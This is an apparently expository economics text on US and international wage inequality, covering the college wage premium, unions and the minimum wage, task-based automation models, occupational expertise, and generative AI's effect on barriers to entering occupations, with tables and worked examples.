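Autor and colleagues describe a premium that rose from the 1820s to 1914. To join the army figures to a series on male clerks that begins in 1890, they assume that the premium did not change between 1875 and 1890. Goldin and Katz found that the premium for white-collar work was also fairly steady from 1890 to 1910, when the supply of high school graduates and the demand for them both grew by about 1.6 per cent a year. The evidence for a rising premium therefore comes mainly from the figures for army forts.

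### Deskilling in the factory and the wider economy

Frey and Osborne describe nineteenth-century manufacturing technology as largely deskilling, while Katz says demand for more-educated workers grew rapidly from 1820 on. The two accounts are mostly about different workers, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Frey and Osborne's example of men's shirt production includes both kinds of change. A single artisan took 1,439 hours to make 144 shirts, while a factory took 188 man-hours by dividing 39 tasks among 230 workers. Many of these workers did narrow jobs such as cutting and trimming, but the factory also employed foremen, inspectors and an engineer, whom the artisan had not needed.

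Katz and Margo found the same pattern across manufacturing. The table shows, in per cent, how the occupations of American workers changed between 1850 and 1910.

| Type of work | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 3.1 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| Artisans | 39.4 | 22.8 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Machine operatives, labourers and service workers | 57.5 | 65.4 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
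| Farmers and farm managers | – | – | 23.9 | 16.6 |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 28.8 | 13.9 |

In manufacturing, the artisans' share shrank while the groups above and below them grew. In the same factories, operatives replaced artisans, as Frey and Osborne describe, and demand for clerks and managers grew, as Katz describes.

The wider economy did not deskill. Artisans kept their share of all jobs, partly because growing cities needed builders. The share of low-skilled jobs fell from 57.5 to 51.8 per cent, because farm labouring declined more than factory and service work grew. Frey and Osborne acknowledge much of this in a footnote citing an earlier version of Katz and Margo's paper, but still conclude that technology was deskilling within manufacturing.

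Katz and Margo also looked for deskilling in records of individual manufacturers. In 1880, a quarter of establishments reported a wage for skilled mechanics but none for ordinary labourers, which suggests that they employed no labourers. Larger establishments were less likely to report only a mechanics' wage. Establishments with steam power employed more women and children, whom Katz and Margo treat as less skilled on average, but this was because they were larger. Among establishments of similar size, those with steam employed slightly fewer women and children. Dividing the work among many people therefore seems to have reduced the need for craft skill more than steam engines did. Installing and maintaining the engines also required skilled workers.

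The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as skill. The race model measures skill by schooling, so a craftsman who spent years learning his trade counts as unskilled if he never went to high school. By that standard, replacing him with an operative does not reduce the demand for skill. Katz's date of 1820 is also open to question because it depends on treating clerks as representative of educated workers. Nineteenth-century censuses did not record schooling by occupation.

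### The college and high school premiums from 1915

Goldin and Katz measured the premiums directly from 1915 onward, using the Iowa census at first and federal censuses and household surveys for later years. Their college premium compares the hourly pay of people with at least four years of college with that of high school graduates. Their high school premium compares high school graduates with people who left after eighth grade, at about 14. The last two columns show average annual growth since the previous date in the relative supply of college workers and the relative demand for them, with σ set at 1.64.

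| Year | College premium (log points) | High school premium (log points) | Supply growth since previous date | Demand growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 63.8 | 44.0 | – | – |
| 1940 | 49.8 | 34.6 | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 1950 | 31.3 | 21.4 | 2.4% | −0.7% |
| 1960 | 39.6 | 22.9 | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 1970 | 46.5 | 23.0 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 1980 | 39.1 | 22.9 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 1990 | 54.3 | 27.3 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
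| 2000 | 60.1 | 29.8 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The 1915 figures are the least certain. Goldin and Katz measured how much each premium changed in Iowa between 1915 and 1940, then applied that change to the national figure for 1940. For the college premium, they used only men aged 18 to 34. These premiums use hourly pay, so they are not comparable with the weekly-pay premiums in Autor and colleagues' wage equation.

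Both premiums fell between 1915 and 1940 because supply grew faster than demand. The high school movement raised the ratio of high school graduates to people without a diploma by about 5.5 per cent a year. This had a large effect on pay because employers then saw the two groups as quite different. Goldin and Katz estimate an elasticity of substitution between them of about 2 before 1950 and about 5 afterwards, so the same increase in supply would have a much smaller effect today.

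The economist Paul Douglas, who watched white-collar pay fall in the 1920s, suggested two other causes. One was that office machines had made clerical work less skilled. But between 1910 and 1930, relative pay also fell by 25 log points for associate professors and by 14 for newly hired engineers, whose work office machines had not simplified. Male clerks' relative pay fell more, by 38 log points, so the machines may still have contributed to the fall in clerks' pay.

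Douglas also suggested that lower immigration had made less-educated workers scarcer. Goldin and Katz calculate that if immigrants' share of the workforce had not fallen, the relative supply of high school graduates would still have grown by 85 log points between 1910 and 1930, compared with the actual 90. Lower immigration therefore explains very little of the fall in the wage premium.

The college premium fell by another 18.5 log points in the 1940s, even though the supply of college workers was growing more slowly than before. The race model can explain this only if employers' demand for graduates shrank, which is hard to believe over a whole decade. Autor and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to strong unions, a shortage of workers and government pressure on wages during the Second World War.

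Goldin and Katz estimate that these and other temporary influences lowered the 1949 premium by 14 log points. This estimate is the gap between the actual premium and the premium their equation predicts without an adjustment for that year. It can't separate the effect of unions from that of the postwar boom in cars and household appliances, which increased demand for factory workers.

The college premium recovered by 15 log points over the 1950s and 1960s, as demand for college-educated workers outgrew supply. Goldin and Katz think part of the recovery was a return to normal after the war, so they prefer to treat 1940 to 1960 as one period. Supply grew by 2.6 per cent a year in that period and demand by 1.8 per cent, so the race model correctly predicts a lower premium in 1960 than in 1940. The high school premium hardly moved after 1950.

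In the 1970s, the supply of college-educated workers grew almost twice as fast as in the 1960s. Their wage premium fell, which fits the model, but the fall late in the decade was larger than supply could explain. Union contracts in industries such as steel and cars raised pay in line with inflation, plus a real increase based on expected productivity growth. Productivity growth slowed after 1973, but the contracts took years to adjust. Most of the workers they covered had not been to college, so the contracts narrowed the pay gap with graduates. Increases in the minimum wage probably narrowed it further.

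The college premium rose by 21 log points from 1980 to 2000, with about three quarters of the rise in the 1980s. Supply growth halved in that decade while estimated demand growth increased, and both changes raised the premium. The slowdown in supply growth from its 1960–1980 rate accounts for more than half of the 20-year rise, whether σ is 1.64 or 2.5.

### How much of the rise in inequality schooling explains

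The college premium leaves out differences in pay among graduates and among people who never went to college. To include them, Autor and colleagues measured overall wage inequality with the variance of log hourly wages, which is larger when pay is more spread out. They found that changes in the financial return to schooling explained 75 per cent of the growth in this variance between 1980 and 2000.

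They first estimated how much each additional year of education added to hourly pay, in log points:

| Level of education | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| School, up to 12 years | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| College | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| After a bachelor's degree | 6.7 | 13.1 |

They then worked out how much of the growth in inequality came from these changes:

1. They recalculated every worker's 1980 wage using the returns to schooling in 2000, but left everything else about the worker the same.
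2. They measured how much this increased the variance of wages in 1980.
3. They did the reverse, recalculating wages in 2000 with the returns from 1980.
4. They averaged the two results.

In the first step, someone with 12 years of education gains about 14 log points and someone with 16 years gains about 34, so the gap between them widens by 20. Actual variance grew by 0.065 over the two decades, from 0.250 to 0.315. Changes in returns to schooling accounted for about 0.049 of that increase, or 75 per cent.

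The share of the growth in inequality that schooling accounts for depends somewhat on how inequality is measured. Schooling accounts for 65 per cent of the growth in the wage gap between workers near the top and the bottom of the distribution (the 90th and 10th percentiles). Goldin and Katz cite a similar estimate by the economist Thomas Lemieux, who attributed 60 per cent of the increase in wage variance between 1973 and 2005 to larger pay gaps between education groups.

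These figures measure how much of the rise in inequality took the form of higher returns to schooling, but they can't show why returns rose. If weaker unions lowered the pay of high school graduates, for example, the measured return to college would rise, and that rise would count towards the 75 per cent. The calculation is therefore compatible with both the race model and an explanation based on unions and minimum wages.

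### Unions and the minimum wage

Goldin and Katz think institutions amplified the rise in the premium in the early 1980s. A deep recession and tougher bargaining by employers forced unions to accept worse contracts, which reversed their gains of the late 1970s. President Reagan's defeat of the striking air traffic controllers in 1981 encouraged employers to resist unions. Inflation also reduced the real value of the federal minimum wage, which Congress did not raise for most of the decade.

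Other economists give these changes a much larger role. In *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002), David Card and John DiNardo argued that the timing of the rise in inequality did not fit a technological explanation. Inequality rose most in the early 1980s and then largely levelled off, although computers kept improving and spreading through the 1990s. The fall in the minimum wage fits this timing better.

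Lemieux made a related argument in 2006 about inequality among workers with the same education and experience. Pay varies more among older and more educated workers, so it becomes more unequal as they make up more of the workforce. He concluded that much of the apparent growth in this inequality came from the changing mix of workers and did not show that employers wanted more skill. This does not change his estimate of the role of education, which covers pay gaps between education groups.

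In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer attribute slow wage growth for most workers to deliberate policy choices, including those that weakened unions and let the minimum wage lose value. They argue that technology had little to do with it. Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* similarly treats the college wage premium as a measure of workers' bargaining power more than of a degree's value. The premium fell in the 1940s and late 1970s, when unions were strong, which supports this view.

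David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney replied to Card, DiNardo and Lemieux in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008). They examined inequality in the lower and upper halves of the wage distribution separately. The gap between low-paid and middle-paid workers grew sharply in the early 1980s and then stopped growing, as the minimum wage explanation predicts. But the gap between middle-paid and high-paid workers kept growing, even after they allowed for the changing mix of workers. The minimum wage is an unlikely cause of that growth, because it mostly affects people well below the middle.

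The returns to schooling support their reply. The return to a year of education after a bachelor's degree almost doubled between 1980 and 2000. Few people with a bachelor's degree or more earn close to the minimum wage, so the decline in the minimum wage can't explain much of this change. Institutions are a much better explanation for what happened at the bottom of the wage distribution.

### Adding the minimum wage to the race

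Vogel (2023), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, added the real minimum wage to the race model's wage equation to test the two explanations together. Using US data for 1963–2017, he estimated that a 10 per cent fall in the minimum wage eventually raises the college premium by 1.4 to 2.0 per cent.

Between 1979 and 1989, the real minimum wage fell by 27 per cent. Vogel estimates that this raised the college wage premium by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent, about a third of its actual increase, and that slower growth in the supply of graduates raised it by 6.2 to 7.2 per cent, about half. Education therefore had a larger effect than the minimum wage even in the decade that best fits the minimum wage explanation.

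These effects seem too large at first, since few workers earn exactly the minimum wage. Vogel argues that the minimum wage also affects what people earn later. In his model, unemployed people start at the minimum wage when they find work, then move up by getting offers from other employers. Each new employer bargains with the worker over pay, with the worker's current wage as the fallback. A higher minimum therefore improves the worker's position in every later negotiation, although the effect weakens with each move.

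Suppose, for illustration, that people on the minimum wage receive 6 per cent of the total pay of workers without degrees, but only 1 per cent of graduates' pay. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum immediately raises average pay by 0.6 per cent for workers without degrees and by 0.1 per cent for graduates, so the graduate pay premium falls by about 0.5 per cent. If the effect triples as workers move to better jobs, the premium eventually falls by 1.5 per cent.

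Vogel found about this much growth when he compared US states. The effect in the first year was close to what the model predicts from the number of people on the minimum wage, and it roughly tripled over longer periods. The comparison between states is stronger evidence than the national figures because states changed their minimum wages at different times and by different amounts. Many things changed in the United States during the 1980s, and it is hard to separate their effects using a single national series.

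Autor, Katz and Kearney had estimated a similar national equation in 2008 and concluded that supply and demand still played the main role after accounting for the minimum wage. They found a clear effect of the minimum wage when they assumed a straight-line trend in demand, but not when they used a cubic trend, which can bend twice. Vogel reanalyzed their data using trends of up to the sixth degree and found that the minimum wage mattered with every trend except the cubic.

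Vogel's results also bear on a puzzle in the race model, which implies that demand for graduates slowed after about 1990, just as computers were spreading quickly. The real minimum wage stopped falling and later rose, which would have held the premium down. When he accounts for this, the slowdown in demand is much smaller or disappears. Katz includes this result in his 2025 summary of the race.

Vogel wrote in 2023 that the minimum wage played a "central role" in shaping the premium. In the published version, Vogel (2025) says only that it helped shape the premium. The more modest wording better fits his estimates for the 1980s, in which supply played the larger part.

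The minimum wage might also affect the supply of educated workers. Barany (2016), in *The Minimum Wage and Inequality*, points out that it changes the relative price of skills, and therefore the incentive to get an education. A lower minimum wage makes work without a degree less attractive, so more people may go to college, which would gradually push the college wage premium back down.

### Evidence from other countries

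Computers spread through all rich countries at about the same time. If computers raised demand for graduates by similar amounts everywhere, the graduate wage premium should have risen most in the countries where the supply of graduates grew most slowly.

Canada is a nearly ideal comparison for the United States because the two economies are so similar. In *Wages, Skills, and Technology in the United States and Canada* (1998), Kevin Murphy, Craig Riddell and Paul Romer found that the pay of university graduates relative to high school graduates rose sharply in the United States during the 1980s and 1990s but fell slightly in Canada, where the supply of graduates had grown faster. The equation that Katz and Murphy had estimated for the United States also explained the difference between the two countries, with demand growing at the same rate in both. This is some of the best evidence for the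 race model because Katz and Murphy had not used Canadian data to estimate the equation.

Britain is harder to explain. The share of people with degrees tripled between 1993 and 2015, according to Richard Blundell, David Green and Wenchao Jin's *The UK as a Technological Follower* (2022), yet the graduate premium stayed almost flat.

Tripling the share of graduates raises the log of their relative supply by at least 1.10, whatever the starting share. To keep the premium flat, demand would have had to grow by at least 5 per cent a year for 22 years. In Goldin and Katz's estimates, US demand grew that fast only in the 1980s. It would be a remarkable coincidence if British demand had matched such a large expansion in supply.

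Blundell and his colleagues argue that the growing supply of graduates created the demand for them. As graduates became plentiful, British firms gave employees more responsibility for decisions, a way of working that firms in more advanced economies had already developed. This resembles Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, except that British firms adopted existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The race model can describe the result, but its usual assumption that demand grows independently of supply seems to be wrong for Britain.

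Since 1980, the college premium has risen much less in Germany than in the United States. Equitable Growth's brief describes a model by Matthias Doepke and Ruben Gaetani in which employment protection explains much of the difference. German employers find it harder to dismiss people, so workers stay longer and employers have more reason to train them. Workers without degrees therefore gain skills on the job that similar American workers often don't. In the race model, this training, like short courses, is indistinguishable from weaker demand for graduates.

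The largest test, Amory Gethin's *Distributional Growth Accounting* (2025), covers almost the whole world. Gethin combined surveys from most countries with estimates of the return to schooling to calculate how much lower incomes would have been if education had not improved since 1980. He allowed for the fact that a larger supply of educated workers lowers their relative pay and raises everyone else's. By his estimates, better education accounted for about 45 per cent of global economic growth between 1980 and 2019, and about 60 per cent of income growth among the world's poorest fifth.

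Gethin also found that skill-biased technological change made a significant part of these gains possible, because rising demand for skilled workers kept the return to schooling from falling as more people went to school. In the United States, similar demand growth widened the pay gap after 1980 because education did not keep up. Gethin's figures depend on how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with another, which economists know even less precisely for poor countries than for the United States.

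## How automating tasks changes wages

The race model explains pay differences between groups of workers better than it explains changes in what each group's pay can buy. In their review of Goldin and Katz's book, Acemoglu and Autor report that between 1979 and 1992, earnings after inflation fell by 12 log points for American men with a high school diploma or some college, and by 20 for those who had not finished high school. Pay for these groups recovered slightly between 1993 and 2003 but never regained its 1980 level.

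Wages for men with exactly a four-year degree rose only 13 log points in the three decades after 1979. A large part of the rise in the college wage premium therefore came from falling pay for people without degrees.

### Why two groups are not enough

In the race model, high school pay is (1 − α)·b^ρ·L_U^(ρ−1)·Q^(1−ρ). If technology makes graduates more productive, only total output, Q, changes in this formula, and high school pay rises with it. With σ at 1.62, each extra 1 per cent of output adds about 0.6 per cent to high school pay. Graduates gain more than that, so the premium widens even though nobody becomes worse off. A growing surplus of high school workers could lower their pay, but after 1979 their numbers were shrinking relative to graduates.

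A rise in α, the share of work activities that goes to college graduates, can make high school workers poorer. Goldin and Katz allow α to change over time. Acemoglu and Autor object that the equation doesn't explain which technologies would change α, or why.

The race model also has only one pay gap, so it can't describe polarisation, in which middle-paid work declines relative to both low-paid and high-paid work. Between 1979 and 2007, the share of Americans working in sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 58.9 to 47.5 per cent. By 2010, after the recession, it was 44.5 per cent. Middle-paid occupations' share of employment also fell in all 16 European countries covered by one study, by an average of 8 percentage points between 1993 and 2006.

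Pay followed a similar pattern. From 1988 to 2008, men's hourly wages grew more slowly in the middle of the distribution than near the top or the bottom. An economist could fit the two-group model to this pattern by assuming that the spread of ability within each group changed in a way that would produce it, but Acemoglu and Autor consider that assumption ad hoc without evidence for it.

### Who does which task

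Acemoglu and Autor's alternative, which they published in full in 2011, starts from tasks:

1. Production consists of many tasks, which the model ranks from simple to complex.
2. Low-, middle- and high-skilled workers can all do any task, but the more skilled groups have a larger advantage in more complex ones.
3. Employers give each task to whoever does it most cheaply. The low-skilled group ends up with the simplest tasks and the high-skilled group with the most complex.
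4. At the boundary between two groups, both cost the same. The boundary moves when wages or technology change.
5. Machines compete for tasks on the same terms. Automation occurs when a machine becomes the cheapest way to do something that people had been doing.

The race model is a special case of the task model, with two groups of workers and fixed boundaries between their tasks. Frey and Osborne's 2013 production function is also a simple task model, with only two kinds of task.

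In the version that Acemoglu and Autor use, employers spend the same amount on every task. A group's total pay is then its share of the tasks multiplied by total output, which gives a short wage formula:

wage = output × the group's share of tasks ÷ the number of workers in the group

Automation affects a group's wage in two opposite ways. It raises output because machines do some tasks more cheaply (the productivity effect), but it also reduces the group's share of tasks (the displacement effect). Workers in other groups benefit from the higher output without losing any tasks, so their pay rises.

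### When the gain is too small

A hypothetical economy has ten tasks and produces $3,000 of output an hour. Low-skilled workers do two of the tasks, middle-skilled workers five and high-skilled workers three. Machines then take over one of the middle group's tasks. Firms pay $24 to rent machines for the work that a person did in an hour for $30. They can rent as many machines as they want at that price, and for now workers can't move to another group's tasks.

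| | Workers | Hourly wage before | Machines cost $24 | Machines cost $9.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | 30 | $20.00 | $22.64 | $25.00 |
| Middle-skilled | 50 | $30.00 | $27.17 | $30.00 |
| High-skilled | 20 | $45.00 | $50.94 | $56.25 |
| Total hourly pay | 100 | $3,000 | $3,056 | $3,375 |

When machines cost $24, output rises by 13 per cent, or 12.4 log points. But the middle group now has four tasks instead of five, which lowers its wage by 22.3 log points. After the gain from higher output, its wage is down 9.9 log points, to $27.17. The ten people who did the automated task crowd into the other four tasks. Most of the extra output pays for the machines, and total pay rises by less than 2 per cent.

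The last column gives the break-even point. Middle-skilled workers avoid a pay cut only if the machines cost $9.83 or less, about a third of the original wage. A machine that is slightly cheaper than a person is therefore worse for the people it replaces than one that is much cheaper. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the use of slightly cheaper machines "so-so" automation, because it displaces workers without adding much to productivity.

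If middle-skilled workers can move into other groups' tasks, some of their wage loss spreads to those groups. Acemoglu and Autor expect them to take over tasks where the other group's advantage over them is smallest. If they are much worse than high-skilled workers at complex work, they mostly move into simpler work and lower the pay of people already doing it.

Workers can lose tasks to other workers as well as to machines. When technology makes high-skilled workers more productive, employers may give them work that middle-skilled workers used to do. Unless the middle group can take over enough simpler work in return, its pay may fall, an effect that can't occur in the race model.

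Acemoglu and Autor apply the model to the past by assuming that computers mainly took over routine tasks, many of which middle-skilled workers did. With this assumption, the model accounts for both the falling pay and the decline in middle-skilled jobs. They admit that the model was to some degree "purpose-built to interpret" these facts, so its fit to them is weak evidence that it is right. Stronger evidence has to come from testing its predictions about which workers lost most.

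### Measuring task displacement

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) tested this kind of prediction in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*. They sorted American workers into about 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants, and compared how the groups' pay changed between 1980 and 2016.

Nobody recorded how many tasks each group lost to machines, so they estimated it in three steps:

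1. For each of 49 industries, they measured the fall in the labour share, which is the part of the industry's income that goes to workers. They treated a fall as a sign of automation.
2. They divided each industry's loss among groups according to how heavily each group specialised in the industry's routine jobs.
3. They added up a group's losses across industries, giving more weight to industries where the group had earned more of its pay in 1980.

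Suppose a group of workers earned 40 per cent of its pay in car manufacturing and, within that industry, was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average worker. If the labour share then fell by 20 per cent in car manufacturing and did not fall in the group's other industries, the group's task displacement is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20, or 12 per cent.

Groups with more task displacement had much worse wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the differences between US groups in how their pay changed over the period. They also estimate that automation reduced the real wages of men without a high school diploma by 8.8 per cent, a fall that better technology for graduates couldn't produce in the race model. Katz includes the study in his evidence for technology's effect on wages, and notes that it combines small productivity gains with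 large effects on pay.

The most serious doubt is about the first step, because an industry's labour share can fall without automation. A few firms may gain the power to charge higher prices, companies may move work abroad, or a union may collapse and pay drop. Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for market power and declining unions, and the relationship still held. They also repeated the analysis using only the part of each industry's decline associated with robots, specialised machinery and software. This is a better measure of automation, but industries that bought more machines may still have differed from the others in ways that affected pay.

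The second step assumes that an industry automated only routine tasks, and that its routine workers in every group lost those tasks at the same rate. The measure can't show whether one group lost the hardest-to-learn part of its work while another lost only its paperwork.

A comparison between groups also shows only how their wages changed relative to each other. The 8.8 per cent fall in real wages comes from adding a model of the whole economy, so it depends on more assumptions than the 50 to 70 per cent estimate.

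Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate concerns which groups fell behind after 1980. The race model addresses why the college premium stopped falling and began to rise, and it attributes most of that swing after 1979 to slower growth in the supply of graduates. They can both be right, because demand could have been moving away from routine workers at a fairly steady rate for decades, with its effect on the premium hidden until growth in the supply of graduates slowed.

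In *Automation* (2023), a survey of the research, Restrepo finds "wide qualitative support" for the task model's implications. He helped develop the theory, and his judgement is more about the direction of the effects than their size.

### Enabling and replacing technologies

Frey divides technologies in a similar way in *The Technology Trap* (2019). A replacing technology takes over existing tasks and makes the skills behind them redundant, as the power loom did with handloom weavers' skills. An enabling technology makes people more productive in work they still do, or lets them do something new. The telescope, for example, allowed astronomers to study Jupiter's moons without putting anyone out of work. Katz similarly distinguishes innovations that automate work from those that augment it.

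Frey uses the distinction to explain why some periods of fast progress were bad for workers. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker grew by 46 per cent but real weekly wages by only 12 per cent, according to the economic historian Robert Allen. Frey argues that the early factories mostly replaced artisans, and that wages caught up when later technologies enabled more people than they replaced. He thinks computers brought back the earlier pattern. The "trap" in his title is political, because people who expect to lose their livelihoods may resist a technology, and rulers who fear unrest may block it.

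In the task model, replacing technologies displace workers from tasks, while enabling technologies raise output without reducing people's share of tasks. A replacing technology can still raise the pay of the workers it displaces if it is cheap enough. In the invented economy, this happens when machines cost less than $9.83.

Whether a technology is replacing or enabling can depend on the worker. Satellite navigation replaced experienced taxi drivers' skills but helped newcomers do the job. A technology can also replace some tasks within a job and enable others, as computers did for airline gate agents. To predict how pay in such a job will change, economists need to know which tasks the technology replaced.

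### Two kinds of clerk

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares clerks who kept accounts with clerks who kept track of stock. Both occupations involved a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers then changed both extensively. The paper measures pay as the average hourly wage, adjusted for inflation.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
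| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell and their pay rose, while the number of stock clerks rose and their pay fell. Counting only the tasks each occupation lost would suggest similar outcomes for both.

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by which tasks were left. Computers took over basic bookkeeping, the easier part of an accounting clerk's job, and left the problem-solving. For stock clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as calculating prices and compiling inventories, and left counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do.

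Autor and Thompson's model makes two assumptions that the standard task model doesn't. The first is that expertise forms a ladder, so workers can do every task at or below their own level but none above it. The second is that tasks come in bundles, so anyone who takes a job must do all of its tasks that machines don't do. For example, professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. In the standard model, employers can assign each task separately to the cheapest worker.

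The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter an occupation. If machines take over all the expert tasks in a job, anyone can do what remains. New workers come in, and pay falls to the level of other jobs that need no training. The newcomers gain because their previous options were worse, while the people already in the job lose. In the model, automation always raises total output but always leaves somebody worse off.

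Lecture slides from MIT (2026) apply the argument to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| | Expert tasks automated | Inexpert tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Rises | Rises |
| Average expertise of the remaining work | Falls | Rises |
| Employment | Rises | Unchanged or falls |
| Wages | Unchanged or fall | Rise |

The argument is easier to follow for expert tasks than for inexpert ones. Under the model's rule, removing an easy task disqualifies nobody, because everyone in the job could already do the hardest one. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that workers then have to concentrate on the difficult work, which excludes the less expert. This explanation is plausible if some clerks were good at routine entries and only passable at the rest, but it relaxes the rule that workers either can do a task or can't.

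A simpler explanation for the shrinking number of accounting clerks is that companies may need fewer of them if each clerk gets through far more work. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output is sensitive enough to its price, but they acknowledge that the explanation is plausible.

### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the theory across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to infer how much expertise each task requires. Specialists develop words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do, so a task description containing rare words that usually appear in one field probably describes expert work. "Elasticity" counts as an expert word because it usually appears in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on many subjects, so it indicates less expertise.

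The method can mistake everyday words such as "mop" for expert ones because they are rare in print, so Autor and Thompson corrected for such cases with a list of words that most nine- and ten-year-olds know. It also works badly in some fields, including management. Still, in 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 31 log points more, or 17 after allowing for the share of graduates, so the measure captures something that a degree doesn't.

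They then compared the task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. By 2018, relative pay had fallen in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and risen in those that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction from pay, as the theory predicts.

The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations grew and paid better when they gained tasks. When they lost tasks, they shrank, but their relative pay did not fall on average. This fits poorly with the standard task model, in which losing tasks lowers pay unless higher productivity makes up for it.

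A task can disappear from a job description for reasons unrelated to machines, so Autor and Thompson ran a further test. For each occupation, they calculated how removing all of its 1977 routine tasks would have changed its average expertise. Occupations that stood to lose expertise this way did lose it over the next four decades, and their relative pay fell, while relative pay rose in those that stood to gain expertise. The prediction uses only the 1977 tasks, so later changes in pay can't have influenced it. Losing more routine tasks also lowered pay in this test, which supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach.

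The results help explain why computers clearly reduced employment in routine occupations but did not consistently reduce pay. If routine tasks were the hard part of some jobs and the easy part of others, automating them should have lowered pay in the first group and raised it in the second.

However, these are averages for occupations, not for the people in them. If the less skilled bookkeepers left, their occupation's average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. A clerk who lost her job in 1995 did not benefit from the higher pay of those who stayed.

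### AI and the barriers to entry

Generative AI can lower barriers to entering an occupation without fully automating a task. With AI guidance, a nurse practitioner might handle parts of a diagnosis that used to require a doctor, and a paralegal might draft documents that used to require a lawyer. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, treat this as a change in the supply of labour. In the race model, technology affects demand and schools determine supply, whereas in their model AI affects both, because it changes how many people are qualified for each occupation.

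They describe a race between productivity and scarcity. With the usual CES form of demand, it has the same structure as the race model's wage equation:

change in an occupation's wage = [(ε − 1)/ε] × productivity gain − (1/ε) × growth in its labour supply

Here ε is the elasticity of demand for the occupation's labour. Suppose it is 2 and AI raises productivity by 20 log points. The wage then rises by 5 log points if the number of people doing the work grows by 10, and falls by 5 if it grows by 30.

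Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate the expertise required for 19,265 O\*NET tasks, then rate it again assuming the worker had an AI assistant. They also removed tasks that AI could do alone. From these ratings, they estimated how many more workers could qualify for each occupation. Occupations with nearly identical AI exposure had very different increases in potential supply, so exposure scores are a poor guide to these increases.

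Their simulations have different results for different parts of the wage distribution:

- Low-paid workers get little direct help from AI, but their pay rises because some of their colleagues move up to better jobs.
- Workers in the upper middle become more productive, but face more competition from people who can now do their jobs.
- Workers at the very top gain most. Their productivity rises, and few people are close to qualifying for their jobs even with AI.

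Lower barriers reduce inequality between occupations, while productivity gains increase it. When Hosseini and Lichtinger combine the two, productivity has the larger effect, so inequality rises.

A more detailed version accounts for the time it takes to retrain. It is much easier for a nurse to become a doctor than to become a lawyer, even if medicine and law need similar amounts of expertise. Considered alone, lower barriers reduce inequality between occupations by about 9 per cent in the long run, and about 80 per cent of that effect occurs within nine years. This estimate excludes productivity gains, so it isn't a forecast that inequality will fall.

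These results all depend on language models' estimates of how much easier AI makes each task, which Hosseini and Lichtinger say are difficult to validate. Their simulations also leave out new tasks and the speed at which companies adopt AI. They cite some independent support from Klein Teeselink and Carey, whose study of job postings in 39 countries found that after ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation increased the expertise a job required, but not where it reduced it.

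Licensing could also prevent the extra supply of workers. AI may enable a paralegal to draft a contract as well as a lawyer, but a law that reserves the work for lawyers would still protect lawyers' pay.

### How supply responds to lost tasks

Frey and Osborne's framework provides a judgement about which tasks machines can do, which the task model takes as given. It leaves out how much the machines cost and how difficult the workers' remaining tasks are, and pay depends on both. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of computerisation. The occupation's history since 1980 suggests that much of the clerks' work could be automated while pay rose for those who remained.

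The race model adds the response of supply, which can reverse the first effect on pay. In the invented economy, automation cut the middle-skilled wage from $30 to $27.17 and raised the high-skilled wage from $45 to $50.94. That gives middle-skilled workers a much stronger reason to retrain. If five of the 50 do so, and become as productive as the existing high-skilled workers, the wages change again:

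| | Before automation | After automation | After five workers retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | $20.00 | $22.64 | $23.27 |
| Middle-skilled | $30.00 | $27.17 | $31.03 |
| High-skilled | $45.00 | $50.94 | $41.89 |

The 45 workers who never retrained now earn more than they did before automation, because fewer people are competing for the four tasks they have left. High-skilled workers now earn less than they did before automation. Education has narrowed the pay gap, as Goldin and Katz would expect, but it has not restored the task that the middle group lost.

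Retraining a tenth of the middle group would take years in a real economy, and many of the new graduates would be young people entering the workforce rather than the workers whose pay fell. Retraining also works only if machines don't take over the tasks that people train for. Suppose machines had instead taken over one of the high-skilled group's three tasks, at half the cost of a person. High-skilled pay would fall from $45 to about $35, and middle-skilled pay would rise from $30 to about $35. A middle-skilled worker would then gain nothing by retraining, and an economist using the race model would record a fall in the relative demand for skill.

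## The college wage premium since 2000

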